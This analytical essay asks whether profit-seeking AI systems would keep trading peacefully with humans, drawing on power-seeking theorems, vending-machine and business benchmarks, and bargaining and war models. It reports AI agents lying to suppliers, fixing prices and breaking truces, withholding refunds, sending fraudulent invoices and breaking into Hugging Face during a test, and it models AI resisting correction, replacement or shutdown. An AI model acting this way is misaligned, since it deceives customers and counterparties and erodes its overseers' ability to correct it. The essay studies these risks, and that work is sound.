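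In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published another theorem, about keeping options open. Suppose an agent can either enter a room that leads to several others or switch itself off permanently. Of all the ways to rearrange the rewards among the outcomes, at least as many favour entering the room as favour switching off. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents would tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that they would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

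Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies by imagining Dreamland, a very large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave. If Dreamland replaces the off state, it offers the most options, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is little different from being off, in which case counting options was never a good way to predict what an agent would do. He adds that the theorem describes what an agent would do if someone had shuffled its rewards, but an agent acts on the rewards it has.

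Dreamland is a good objection to counting options, but an agent with an unfinished job still has the ordinary reason to avoid shutdown. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. He defines power by which outcomes an agent can bring about and with what probabilities, and shows that an agent with randomly chosen goals tends to prefer more of it. But there is often no general answer to which of two options gives more power. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly wants to avoid the few it hates, while one that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants a better chance of the few it likes.

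Tarsney concludes that the tendency to seek power is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would appeal to almost any agent. It may be little use in a world where many actors hold power, because even the strongest can't hope to rule everything and trying to is dangerous. Human-level AI systems would at first live in a world like that, among governments, companies and one another. Tarsney's result therefore gives Barnett some support for the early years of the scenario, but much less if a few systems become far more powerful than the rest.

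Thorstad also thinks that scruples can stop an agent that wants power from seizing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the rule of law. The usefulness of power to AI systems is therefore not enough to show that they would disempower humanity to get it. They would also have to care very little about the harm.

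He expects AI trained on human writing to understand why such harm is wrong. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer that had to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to speed up the research by giving everyone tumours. This is weak evidence about what an AI system would do with real money or power at stake, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so even though they could probably have explained why hacking is wrong.

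## How do AI agents behave when they do business?

The way an AI model runs a business is stronger evidence of how it behaves than its answer to an imaginary case. Much of this evidence comes from tests such as *Vending-Bench 2*, which Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, built to see how well agents work alone for long periods. The agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It looks for wholesalers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to exploit it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be judged only on its bank balance at the end of the year.

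Early models often failed because they lost track of what they were doing. Petersson (2025) found in *Vending-Bench* that two of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, made a profit in most runs of the original test. But every model had some runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into a "meltdown" loop that it rarely escaped. The best models now work steadily through the year. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* added three models to the results and compared their conduct with that of earlier ones. The balances below are averages over five or six runs.

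| Model | Final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, joined price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
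| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The model that earned the most was honest, so lying wasn't necessary to win the test. But four of these six models lied to suppliers without being told to.

### Cartels and broken truces

In 2024, before these tests existed, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put agents based on GPT-4 in charge of prices in a simulated market. The agents couldn't communicate and weren't told to collude, but they soon charged more than competing sellers would. Small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged.

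In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' test, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another, so they can openly agree on prices. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that urgently needed stock.

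Later Claude models didn't improve steadily. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.8, the May 2026 model, still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors, and it no longer lied about refunds or used its supplies to dictate a rival's prices. Two weeks later, much of the earlier behaviour returned in another Claude model, Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

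In July, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale for less than $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 also cut its price to $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

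A simplified example shows why an agent whose only goal is profit might propose such a deal and then break it. Suppose two vending machines stand side by side. Each day 100 people buy a drink from the cheaper one, or split evenly if the prices are the same.

| | Seller A's daily profit | Seller B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Price war, both charge $1.60 | $5 | $5 |
| Both keep to $2.15 | $32.50 | $32.50 |
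| A charges $2.14, B charges $2.15 | $64 | $0 |
| Both charge $2.14 | $32 | $32 |

The deal earns each seller more than six times as much as the price war, but A can make an extra $31.50 on the day it cheats. If B then matches the new price, as Opus 5 did, A earns only 50 cents a day less than it would under the deal, so it stays ahead for two months. If B starts a price war instead, A earns $27.50 a day less than under the deal and is worse off by the war's second day. The sellers could act in these ways without disliking each other or wanting anything beyond a larger bank balance.

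Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that it broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. It identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later moved towards similar deals. Opus 5 still finished behind Sol. The Japanese site TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi.

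Two months later, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either. Four games are too few to establish that the problem is gone, and Fable 5 shows that it can come back. But Opus 5.5 had the same incentive to collude as Opus 5, so the change in behaviour probably came from Anthropic's training.

### Invented quotes and missing refunds

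Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up.

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda, and the supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. If the machine sold 20 sodas a day, the lie would save $7 a day for a business that made about $24 a day on average.

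GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept selling stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. Customers also did badly. Opus 5 refunded a total of $8.54 in six arena games. It never lied directly to customers in its solo runs, according to Inc. Russia, but it deliberately ignored requests for refunds it owed.

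If an unpaid refund doesn't reduce later sales, paying it can only lower the agent's balance. The arena's management accepted complaints but never acted on them, so the agents were in the same position as Thompson's AI when humans do nothing about theft. A company that used such an agent in practice would face courts, card companies and bad reviews, which would probably make the agent more honest wherever a customer could catch it cheating.

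The instruction also gives the agent a kind of ambition for a year, because no balance is ever high enough. Vending-Bench is therefore a poor guide to how an AI system would trade if its goal could be fully met. It is a better guide to what happens when an ordinary owner tells a system to maximise profit, as owners are quite likely to do.

Owners wouldn't necessarily favour the dishonest models, so competition doesn't automatically produce the selection for misaligned systems that Mohseni fears. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessor and earned less, but Andon Labs found that at its highest setting it compressed its memory more than twice as often, which may have hurt its results. GPT-6 Astra earned about $1,100 more than GPT-6 Sol without lying. But Astra cost $810 a year to run, compared with $104 for Sol, which reduces its lead to about $380, less than the margin of error on Astra's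 score. An owner looking only at profit would have little reason to prefer either GPT model.

These results may also reflect how the models play games more than how they would do business. Inc. Russia reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the researchers treat the test as a set of individual observations, not a firm basis for ranking models by honesty. People who bluff at poker don't usually cheat their suppliers. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, replies that people can generally tell a game from real life, and nobody has yet shown that today's models can.

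### Too nice to run a shop

AI agents running real shops have been cheated more often than they have cheated others. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money in the first phase, which Anthropic says lasted about a month. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

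Newer models with better tools did much better, and weekly losses became rare. Making the agent check prices and delivery times before it quoted them was one of the most effective changes. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to make the shop more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

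These agents sometimes broke the law, or nearly did, because they didn't know the law. They agreed to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, and dropped the plan when someone pointed this out. The shopkeeper also offered an employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful led the models to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". When the Wall Street Journal tried a similar pair of agents in its newsroom, they bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

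Agents that buy can be as easy to exploit as agents that sell. In 2025 Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, in which some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented businesses. The buying agents tended to take the first offer they received, which gave a fast seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better but slower one.

Andon Labs has since tried a full-sized shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco boutique where a Claude agent called Luna manages two human employees and a budget of $100,000. The rent of $7,500 a month would use up most of that in a year. Luna chose the stock and hired the staff. But according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), it failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and didn't tell applicants at the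 start of their interviews that their boss would be an AI. When one applicant asked whether he would speak to a human during the process, Luna truthfully said no. Andon Labs formally employs the staff, and its founders helped with the lease and permits.

Luna also depends on people to staff the shop. Andon Labs had seven office vending machines by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), and the agents running them depend on people too, since they can pay the company to restock the shelves. Agents like these have very little independence.

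### Starting a business from nothing

Agents that have to find their own customers have done far worse than agents running a shop or vending machine, which comes with a location and passing customers. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a start-up gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They made nothing, spent about $360 in real transactions, and cost about $2,800 to run.

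The agents' conduct ranged from fraud to idleness. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled them immediately. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to spend most of its time asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. The start-up ran each model only once, so these results are weak evidence of how often any of them would behave this way. But the money and recipients were real, which weakens the argument that agents misbehave only in games.

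Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a similar test with 15 businesses, five run by models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The agents came up with their own business ideas, such as same-day funeral programmes and a translation service. According to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), an AI-written summary, each agent started with $1,000 and had 77 hours.

| Developer of the models | Sales | Average loss per business |
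|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 | $203 |
| OpenAI | 0 | $89 |
| Google | 1 | $256 |

OpenAI's models lost the least, but they sold nothing. Many human founders would also earn nothing in three days, so these results don't show that agents can't build a business. They do suggest that AI workers can't yet pay for more AI workers out of their own earnings unless people find the customers.

### Breaking in to learn the score

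The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face provides evidence about AI agents' motives outside a simulation. OpenAI agents attacked the company during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of some 1,200 took part. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by a wish to understand how the test was scored.

That is a very modest motive. As far as METR could tell, the agents weren't trying to get rich or take control, but they still did something that would be a crime if people did it. LeCun said they did exactly what people had asked, which is true only in the sense that people had given them a score to care about. Omohundro's chess robot breaks into other machines for much the same reason.

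The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary trade, because an agent already working on a hacking test needs a smaller change in behaviour to commit an illegal break-in than one that buys and sells soda. METR also had to infer the agents' motives from their behaviour and written reasoning, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always show why it acted.

Training may be able to reduce this behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test modelled on the incident, which checks whether an agent with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none. But OpenAI designed its own test around a well-known failure, so a score of zero doesn't show how Astra would behave in a situation its developers hadn't thought of.

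### Would they keep growing?

Some agents tried to extend their power within the game. Opus 5 started a wholesale business and offered rivals discounts if they kept to the retail prices it wanted, threatening a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second vending machine, although its job was to run one. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, in what it called "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Neither model needed to value control for its own sake to do this, because controlling a rival's prices is a good way to increase a bank balance.

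But the tests give an agent little room to grow. Astra multiplied its $500 by 31 in a year, and an investor who could do that every year would soon own most of the world's wealth. A vending machine business can't keep growing like that, because its sales depend on how many people walk past, and having more money doesn't bring more of them. The agent also can't buy shares or data centres, and its business ends after a year. An agent that could operate for decades would have more reason to protect its reputation, but also more to gain from making its competitors dependent on it.

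Christopher Chiu and colleagues came closer to testing growth in 2025, with a simulated gig economy in which language-model agents competed for jobs and developed their skills. A few agents could quickly take over the market, and competition between agents pushed prices down. If the same happened outside a simulation, the winners would do a lot of the work, but customers would get much of the benefit as long as the remaining agents kept competing on price.

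## Would trade stay good for humans once AI no longer needs them?

Luna, the agent that manages a San Francisco boutique, can't open the shop without its human employees. An AI system in that position has to pay people whether or not it cares about them. Mohseni models what happens to such deals as AI systems come to need people less. He calls the relationship a mutualism, a term from biology, if both sides do better than they would without each other, which for humans means better than they did before AI.

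### A voluntary deal that leaves someone poorer

Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year from a village shop. A supermarket opens nearby and takes most of her customers, so the shop would now earn her only $20,000. The supermarket offers her $30,000 to run its bakery counter, and she accepts. Nobody forced her and both sides gain from the deal, but she earns $20,000 a year less than before the supermarket came.

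Her disagreement point is the $20,000 she would earn if she turned the job down, and bargaining guarantees her only that. Her past earnings don't affect the negotiation. Mohseni argues that humans could end up in the same position. AI systems could worsen humans' disagreement point without attacking anyone, just by outbidding people for land, energy and materials.

His model has two parties, the human population and the AI population, which divide one stock of resources between them. The outcome depends mainly on four quantities:

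- The human share is the fraction of all resources that people get.
- Independence is what the AI could produce without people, as a fraction of what it produces with their help. At 0.7, it would lose 30% of its output if people stopped working with it.
- The cost humans can impose is what the AI would lose if bargaining failed and people did it damage, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
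- Care is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to human welfare. The rest of the weight goes to its own goal.

Mohseni makes no claim about what AI systems feel, so "care" describes only how they behave.

In his calculations, human welfare is

1 − e^(−s × x)

where x is the human share and s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, which gives welfare of about 0.63. If AI raises s to 10, people reach 0.63 again with a tenth of the resources.

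### How much would AI have to need people?

Suppose an AI doesn't care about people at all and could produce 100 units with every resource and full human help. It will give up a tenth of the resources only if it gets more than a tenth of its output in return.

| Independence | AI's output without people | AI's output if people help and get a tenth | Largest share worth giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
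| 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 95 | 90 | 5% |

Trade can therefore keep people as well off as before only while independence is below 0.9. The limit is lower if human labour and institutions take more resources to maintain. If people need a fifth of all resources to keep doing the work the AI relies on, trade stops being worthwhile for the AI once independence reaches 0.8.

Greater capability doesn't change this choice. An AI ten times as capable would produce 950 units alone or 900 with people, so it would still work alone. A highly capable system that relied on people for 40% of its output would have good reason to pay them, while a population of human-level AIs with its own mines, robots and power stations might not.

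Noah Smith's argument from comparative advantage implies that people will usually add something to what AI can produce, which keeps independence, in Mohseni's terms, below 1. But trade stays good for people only if they add more than it takes to maintain their previous standard of living. If their work adds 3% to the AI's output, the AI will still hire them, but it will pay them at most 3% of the resources.

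Competition between AI systems for human partners can raise the human share no higher than the full value of human help, which at an independence of 0.95 is half of what people need. Copies of one model, or systems that one company runs, might not compete at all.

Even when trade could benefit everyone, people may not get the benefit. Suppose an AI can produce nothing without human help, but a twentieth of the resources is enough to keep people working. Suppose also that they would lose half their old welfare if bargaining failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives them only that twentieth, which leaves them with 62% of their old welfare. They accept because refusing would leave them with 50%.

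Mohseni calculated the agreement for 16,384 combinations of parameters. Without any care, some division of resources would have left both sides better off in 62% of them, but the two sides reached such an agreement in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the gap. He warns that these percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and don't measure how likely a bad bargain is.

People also undercut each other. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several similar groups, each group ends up with only what it would have if bargaining failed. The exception is a group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. In one of Mohseni's examples, a twentieth of the population controls such an input and stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence from humans reaches 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. Everyone else needs the AI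 to care about them at a much lower level of independence. But Mohseni assumed that everyone else would bargain more weakly and lose more if bargaining failed. Without those assumptions, the gap between the two groups disappears at an independence of 0.5.

### When only the threat of damage is left

An AI that neither needs people nor cares about them loses whatever output it gives them. It would share output only to prevent damage, and it would gain from giving them a tenth only if they could otherwise destroy more than a tenth. If people could destroy 15 of its 100 units, it would do better to give them 10 and keep 90 than to fight and keep 85.

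Human help and the threat of damage add together. At an independence of 0.95, help is worth 5% of output, so a threat to destroy another 8% would take the total to 13%, which is enough.

A threat to destroy a fixed amount matters less to an AI as its output grows. If the same AI could produce 1,000 units and people could still destroy only 15, it would keep 985 by refusing to pay them 100 units and 900 by paying. The threat stays effective only if the possible damage grows along with the AI, as it might if people could cut the power to a fixed fraction of its data centres. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* limits its bargaining analysis to AI of roughly human power because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power widens.

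If only a threat keeps an AI at peace with people, the AI would be better off if people didn't exist, so the relationship is not a mutualism. The AI would also have a reason to look for ways to disarm the people it was paying.

### How much would the AI have to care?

An AI that needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them will leave them a tenth of the resources only if it cares enough about the benefit to them to accept the loss to its own goal.

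Mohseni measures capability by how much of its goal the AI can achieve with each unit of resources. If capability is κ, giving up a tenth costs the AI 0.1κ of its goal and gives people welfare of 0.63. The care it needs is then at least

0.1κ / (0.1κ + 0.63)

This minimum applies however the two sides bargain. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it chooses the share it likes best, and the requirement is higher. The last slice of resources people get adds less to their welfare than the earlier ones, so the AI has to care more to hand it over.

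| Capability | Minimum care under any bargain | Care needed if the AI sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

The 0.99 minimum depends on the units chosen for human welfare and for the AI's goal, so it does not mean "99% aligned". If the unit for the goal were ten times as large, the capability of 1,000 would become 100 and the minimum would fall to 0.94. In any fixed units, though, the minimum approaches 1 as capability grows.

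It does so only if the AI's goal is insatiable. In the model, as the AI gets more capable, another hectare or chip becomes ever more valuable to it relative to what it is worth to people. That assumption may hold for an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, but it is false for one that keeps a city's traffic moving and already has all the computers it can use.

In Mohseni's calculations, about 42% of parameter combinations required care of 0.9 or more when the goal's value grew with capability, but none did when it stayed fixed as capability grew. So a lack of ambition would help a great deal, provided that the AI's owners weren't ambitious either.

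An AI with a satiable goal might also resist correction. Mohseni considers people who value being able to correct the AI and wouldn't give up that ability entirely for any amount of consumption. Suppose this control makes up a fifth of their welfare, the AI is achieving its goal fully, and the AI sets the terms. If people with full control would correct it 10% of the time, it lets them keep that control only if its care is at least 0.33. If they would correct it half of the time, the threshold is 0.71. Better oversight gives the AI more to lose, so it has to care more to accept it.

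Training could also produce care for the wrong thing, such as people's scores on a satisfaction survey instead of their welfare. If only half of the weight in the score reflects welfare, care of 0.9 for the score has the same effect on the bargain as care of 0.82 for welfare itself. Whatever care the AI systems start with also has to survive competition from variants that keep more for themselves.

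### Cheap to keep, or easy to ignore

The obvious answer is that supporting people will take very few resources. If AI makes resources 1,000 times as productive when people use them, people will need only a thousandth as much to match their old welfare.

Mohseni accepts the arithmetic but points out that a sacrifice being small doesn't give anyone a reason to make it. An independent AI that cares nothing for people and can't be harmed by them gains by keeping even the last thousandth. Growth helps people only if the AI cares about them to some extent. If human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, the minimum care required stays at 0.61 however capable the AI becomes. It is doubtful that productivity could rise that fast for food and living space, since technology can reduce the land a person needs only up to a point.

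An AI that doesn't need people might also leave them alone. Barnett has made this argument, and Thompson suggests something similar about self-sufficient AI. Mohseni agrees that if AI systems could get all they wanted without touching anything people have, the mutualism would end but people would be no worse off than before. But he replies that AI systems with insatiable goals would want what people have, and could price people out of it through ordinary bidding.

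That reply is right about tenants but less so about owners. A farmer who owns her field can refuse every offer for it and will sell only if she prefers the money. Mohseni's model has no legal property rights. It divides resources according to what each side could do without the other or to the other, so property lasts only as long as the stronger side respects it. Under a strict trade-only strategy, AI systems would take existing property rights as given and buy what they wanted. The model's most pessimistic results therefore depend on property law failing, or on people having sold or never owned what they need.

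In biology, partnerships between very unequal species can last for a very long time, but Mohseni argues that the weaker partner lasts because the stronger one either still needs it or controls its reproduction. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. In most other species, the majority of the mitochondria's genes have moved into the host's DNA, which gives the host control over the mitochondria. Humans have similar control over farm animals. Humans might survive for a very long time under such control by AI, but few people who hope for a partnership with AI have that in mind.

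### Rights to trade and own property

Unlike bacteria and cattle, humans can sign contracts and go to court, so law might protect them even if the biological comparisons give no grounds for hope. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems legal rights that companies already have: to make and enforce contracts, own property, and sue those who harm them. The paper justifies this by human safety, whether or not AI systems can suffer.

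They begin from the law as it is now, which treats an AI system as its developer's property. A developer whose system shares 40% of its goals would replace it with one that shares 80%. The first system can foresee this and has a reason to resist. Threatening it with punishment adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs chosen for illustration:

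| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking. They both end up with 1,000, although they could have had 3,000.

A simple right not to be switched off probably wouldn't solve this. It helps the AI only by making humans worse off, so the AI would expect humans to withdraw it once the burden became large. A contract in which both sides promise not to fight wouldn't work either, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

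Salib and Goldstein hope to keep the peace with small contracts that courts can enforce, such as a new vaccine for some computing power. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack, and they can go on trading. They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

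The calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but this is true only if both sides are very patient. If each trade is worth 1% less to them than the one before because it comes later, an endless series is worth only 300. To be worth more than 5,000, the series needs a reduction below 0.06% per trade. Parties trading thousands of times a day could easily meet that condition, but parties making one large deal a year could not.

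Trade doesn't remove the danger that one side will attack out of fear, either. If a side expects an attack, it still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting, however much both could have earned by trading.

Another advantage of the proposal is that AI systems with property have something to lose. A court can fine a system that owns money, though the system has no reason to fear the fine if it expects to be deleted whatever it does. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems some other rights, including rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement, because they think these would make humans less safe.

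But the proposed rights would also let AI systems keep and reinvest what they earned, which is their main route to economic dominance. The proposal might therefore help keep the peace in the early years but leave humans with a smaller share of the economy later.

### What happens to those rights when human work is worth little?

If human work adds less to what AI systems can do alone, each trade with humans is worth less to those systems. In the example above, if the gain per trade falls from 3 to 0.03, it takes about 167,000 trades to be worth more than a successful attack, and if the gain falls to zero, no number of trades is enough.

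Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AI systems could still buy land and other resources from people, but only until people had sold them all. After that, the scheme "would fail" unless human labour stayed valuable. They also exclude from their argument AI strong enough to overpower humanity reliably, which might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them.

Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will keep human labour valuable for a long time, perhaps indefinitely, for the reasons Smith gives. Their example is an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers, and which hires people to maintain its servers so it can use its computing power for the search. Like Smith, they accept that the argument fails if the AI is short of energy rather than chips.

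Mohseni's condition is harder to meet. The maintenance work has to be worth more to the AI than the resources people need to live as well as before. If it isn't, people could keep their jobs and their legal rights and still become worse off.

### A country to retire to

The economist Robin Hanson, who built an early model of growth with AI workers, argued in 2009 that people worry too much about giving AI the right values. Someone choosing a country to retire to looks for low prices and safety from thieves, not inhabitants who share her tastes. Hanson thinks people should want the same from AI. While human work is still useful, they should want capable, law-abiding machines to do business with. Later, people will be more like retirees, and should care most that AI systems respect their property.

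Hanson expects that in a vastly richer world, even a modest income from that property would buy a comfortable life. His argument requires AI systems to live under the same law that protects people, but not to hire people or be fond of them. If AI systems use that law to settle their own disputes, they have a selfish reason to keep it working.

However, a pensioner living abroad has protections that humanity might lack. Her own government can complain on her behalf, and a country that robbed its foreign residents would stop attracting new ones. AI systems that robbed humanity would not face that loss, because they would have no later arrivals to attract.

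### Who would enforce the law?

Laws would keep people safe if they still bound AI systems after humans had lost all leverage. Mohseni doesn't deny this, but he objects that somebody has to enforce the laws. If people still control AI, the outcome depends on how much those people care about everyone else. If another AI does the enforcing, it depends on what that AI cares about. If developers build obedience to law into every system, that is a form of alignment, so they still face the same problem of getting AI systems to care.

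But an enforcer can protect people without caring about them. A bank that defends the land register because its own mortgages depend on it also protects customers it has never met. Hanson's and Barnett's arguments both rely on this kind of self-interest. If AI systems policed one another, a system that robbed people would be punished by others as powerful as itself, and the punishment would become more severe as those systems became more powerful. This could provide the penalty that Mohseni's model requires once humans can no longer impose it. His bargaining results don't cover this possibility because they treat all AI systems as a single party.

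The protection holds only if AI systems don't agree to rob people together. Suppose humans own 10% of the world's wealth and AI systems own 90%. Suppose too that taking the human part might set off a wider collapse of property law, which would destroy half of everything. If the chance of a collapse is q, the AI systems can expect to end up with

100(1 − q) + 50q = 100 − 50q

Suppose AI systems own 90% of all resources and humans own 10%, and that stealing the human share could cause a collapse that leaves the AI systems with half of the total. On average, they would gain from the theft only if the chance of collapse were below 20%. If humans owned just 1%, a chance above 2% would be enough to deter them. People would be safer from robbery the smaller their share became, which supports Barnett's view that rich AI systems would have little reason to rob them. But resources in human hands would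 have to become 100 times as productive for that 1% to give people their old standard of living.

AI systems could lower the risk of collapse by excluding humans from the rule, as they could with Barnett's precedent. If people's wealth were held in a separate pension fund, AI systems could cancel it without disturbing any contract among themselves. Removing only the human owners would be much messier if people held the same shares and bonds as AI systems.

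AI systems that gained control of lawmaking could also take humans' wealth legally, by taxing it. Salib and Goldstein consider the reverse danger, that human governments might tax AI systems so heavily that their property rights became worthless. They find some reassurance in the treatment of foreign companies, which can't vote but rarely face such taxes because governments want to keep doing business with them. That incentive wouldn't protect humans living on old investments, who would have property to tax but no further business to offer.

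## How would governments and rivals respond to such rapid growth?

People might act against AI systems long before running out of things to trade with them. A population of AI systems that only traded could grow for years without breaking a law, but its growth would be easy to project. Governments that expected worse terms later could tax the systems heavily, cut off their supply of chips, seize their property or shut them down while this was still easy. The AI systems could anticipate this and prepare, which would give people more reason to act. A trade-only strategy might then lead to a conflict that neither side had wanted.

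### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided. If both know how likely each is to win, they can avoid this loss by splitting what they have in roughly that proportion. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why they sometimes fight anyway. They may disagree about who would win, or they may face a commitment problem, meaning that they can't trust each other to keep a deal.

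Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, modeled two sides that share a yearly income and cannot bind themselves to a future division of it. Either side can use force to lock in a share, but fighting destroys some of the income. If the balance of power shifts far enough and fast enough, no deal can hold and war follows, even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is and will become.

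Suppose humans and AI systems divide a yearly income of 1. Humans would have an 80% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 20% chance from next year on. A war permanently destroys a fifth of the income, and the winner gets the rest. Both sides value a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff now, so this year counts for a tenth of the total and all later years together for nine-tenths.

By fighting now, humans can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year. If they keep the peace, the AI systems can give them at most the whole income this year. From next year the AI systems could expect 0.64 a year by fighting, so they won't settle for less, which leaves at most 0.36 for humans. Peace is therefore worth at most

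0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.424

Humans attack, even though the AI systems have offered them everything for a year and neither side has misjudged anything. A permanent split of 0.7 for humans and 0.3 for the AI systems would leave both better off than war, but the AI systems would have no reason to honour it once they were stronger.

They might also bargain harder than this. If they later gave humans only what humans could get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 a year, peace would be worth just 0.244. The answer also depends on how far the humans' chance of winning falls:

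| Humans' later chance of winning | Value of peace on the best terms humans can expect | Value of peace if the AI systems set the terms | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.424 | 0.244 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

If the later chance is below 0.5, humans fight no matter what the AI systems offer. If it is above 0.75, they keep the peace even if they expect the harshest terms. Between 0.5 and 0.75, their choice depends on how generous they expect the AI systems to be.

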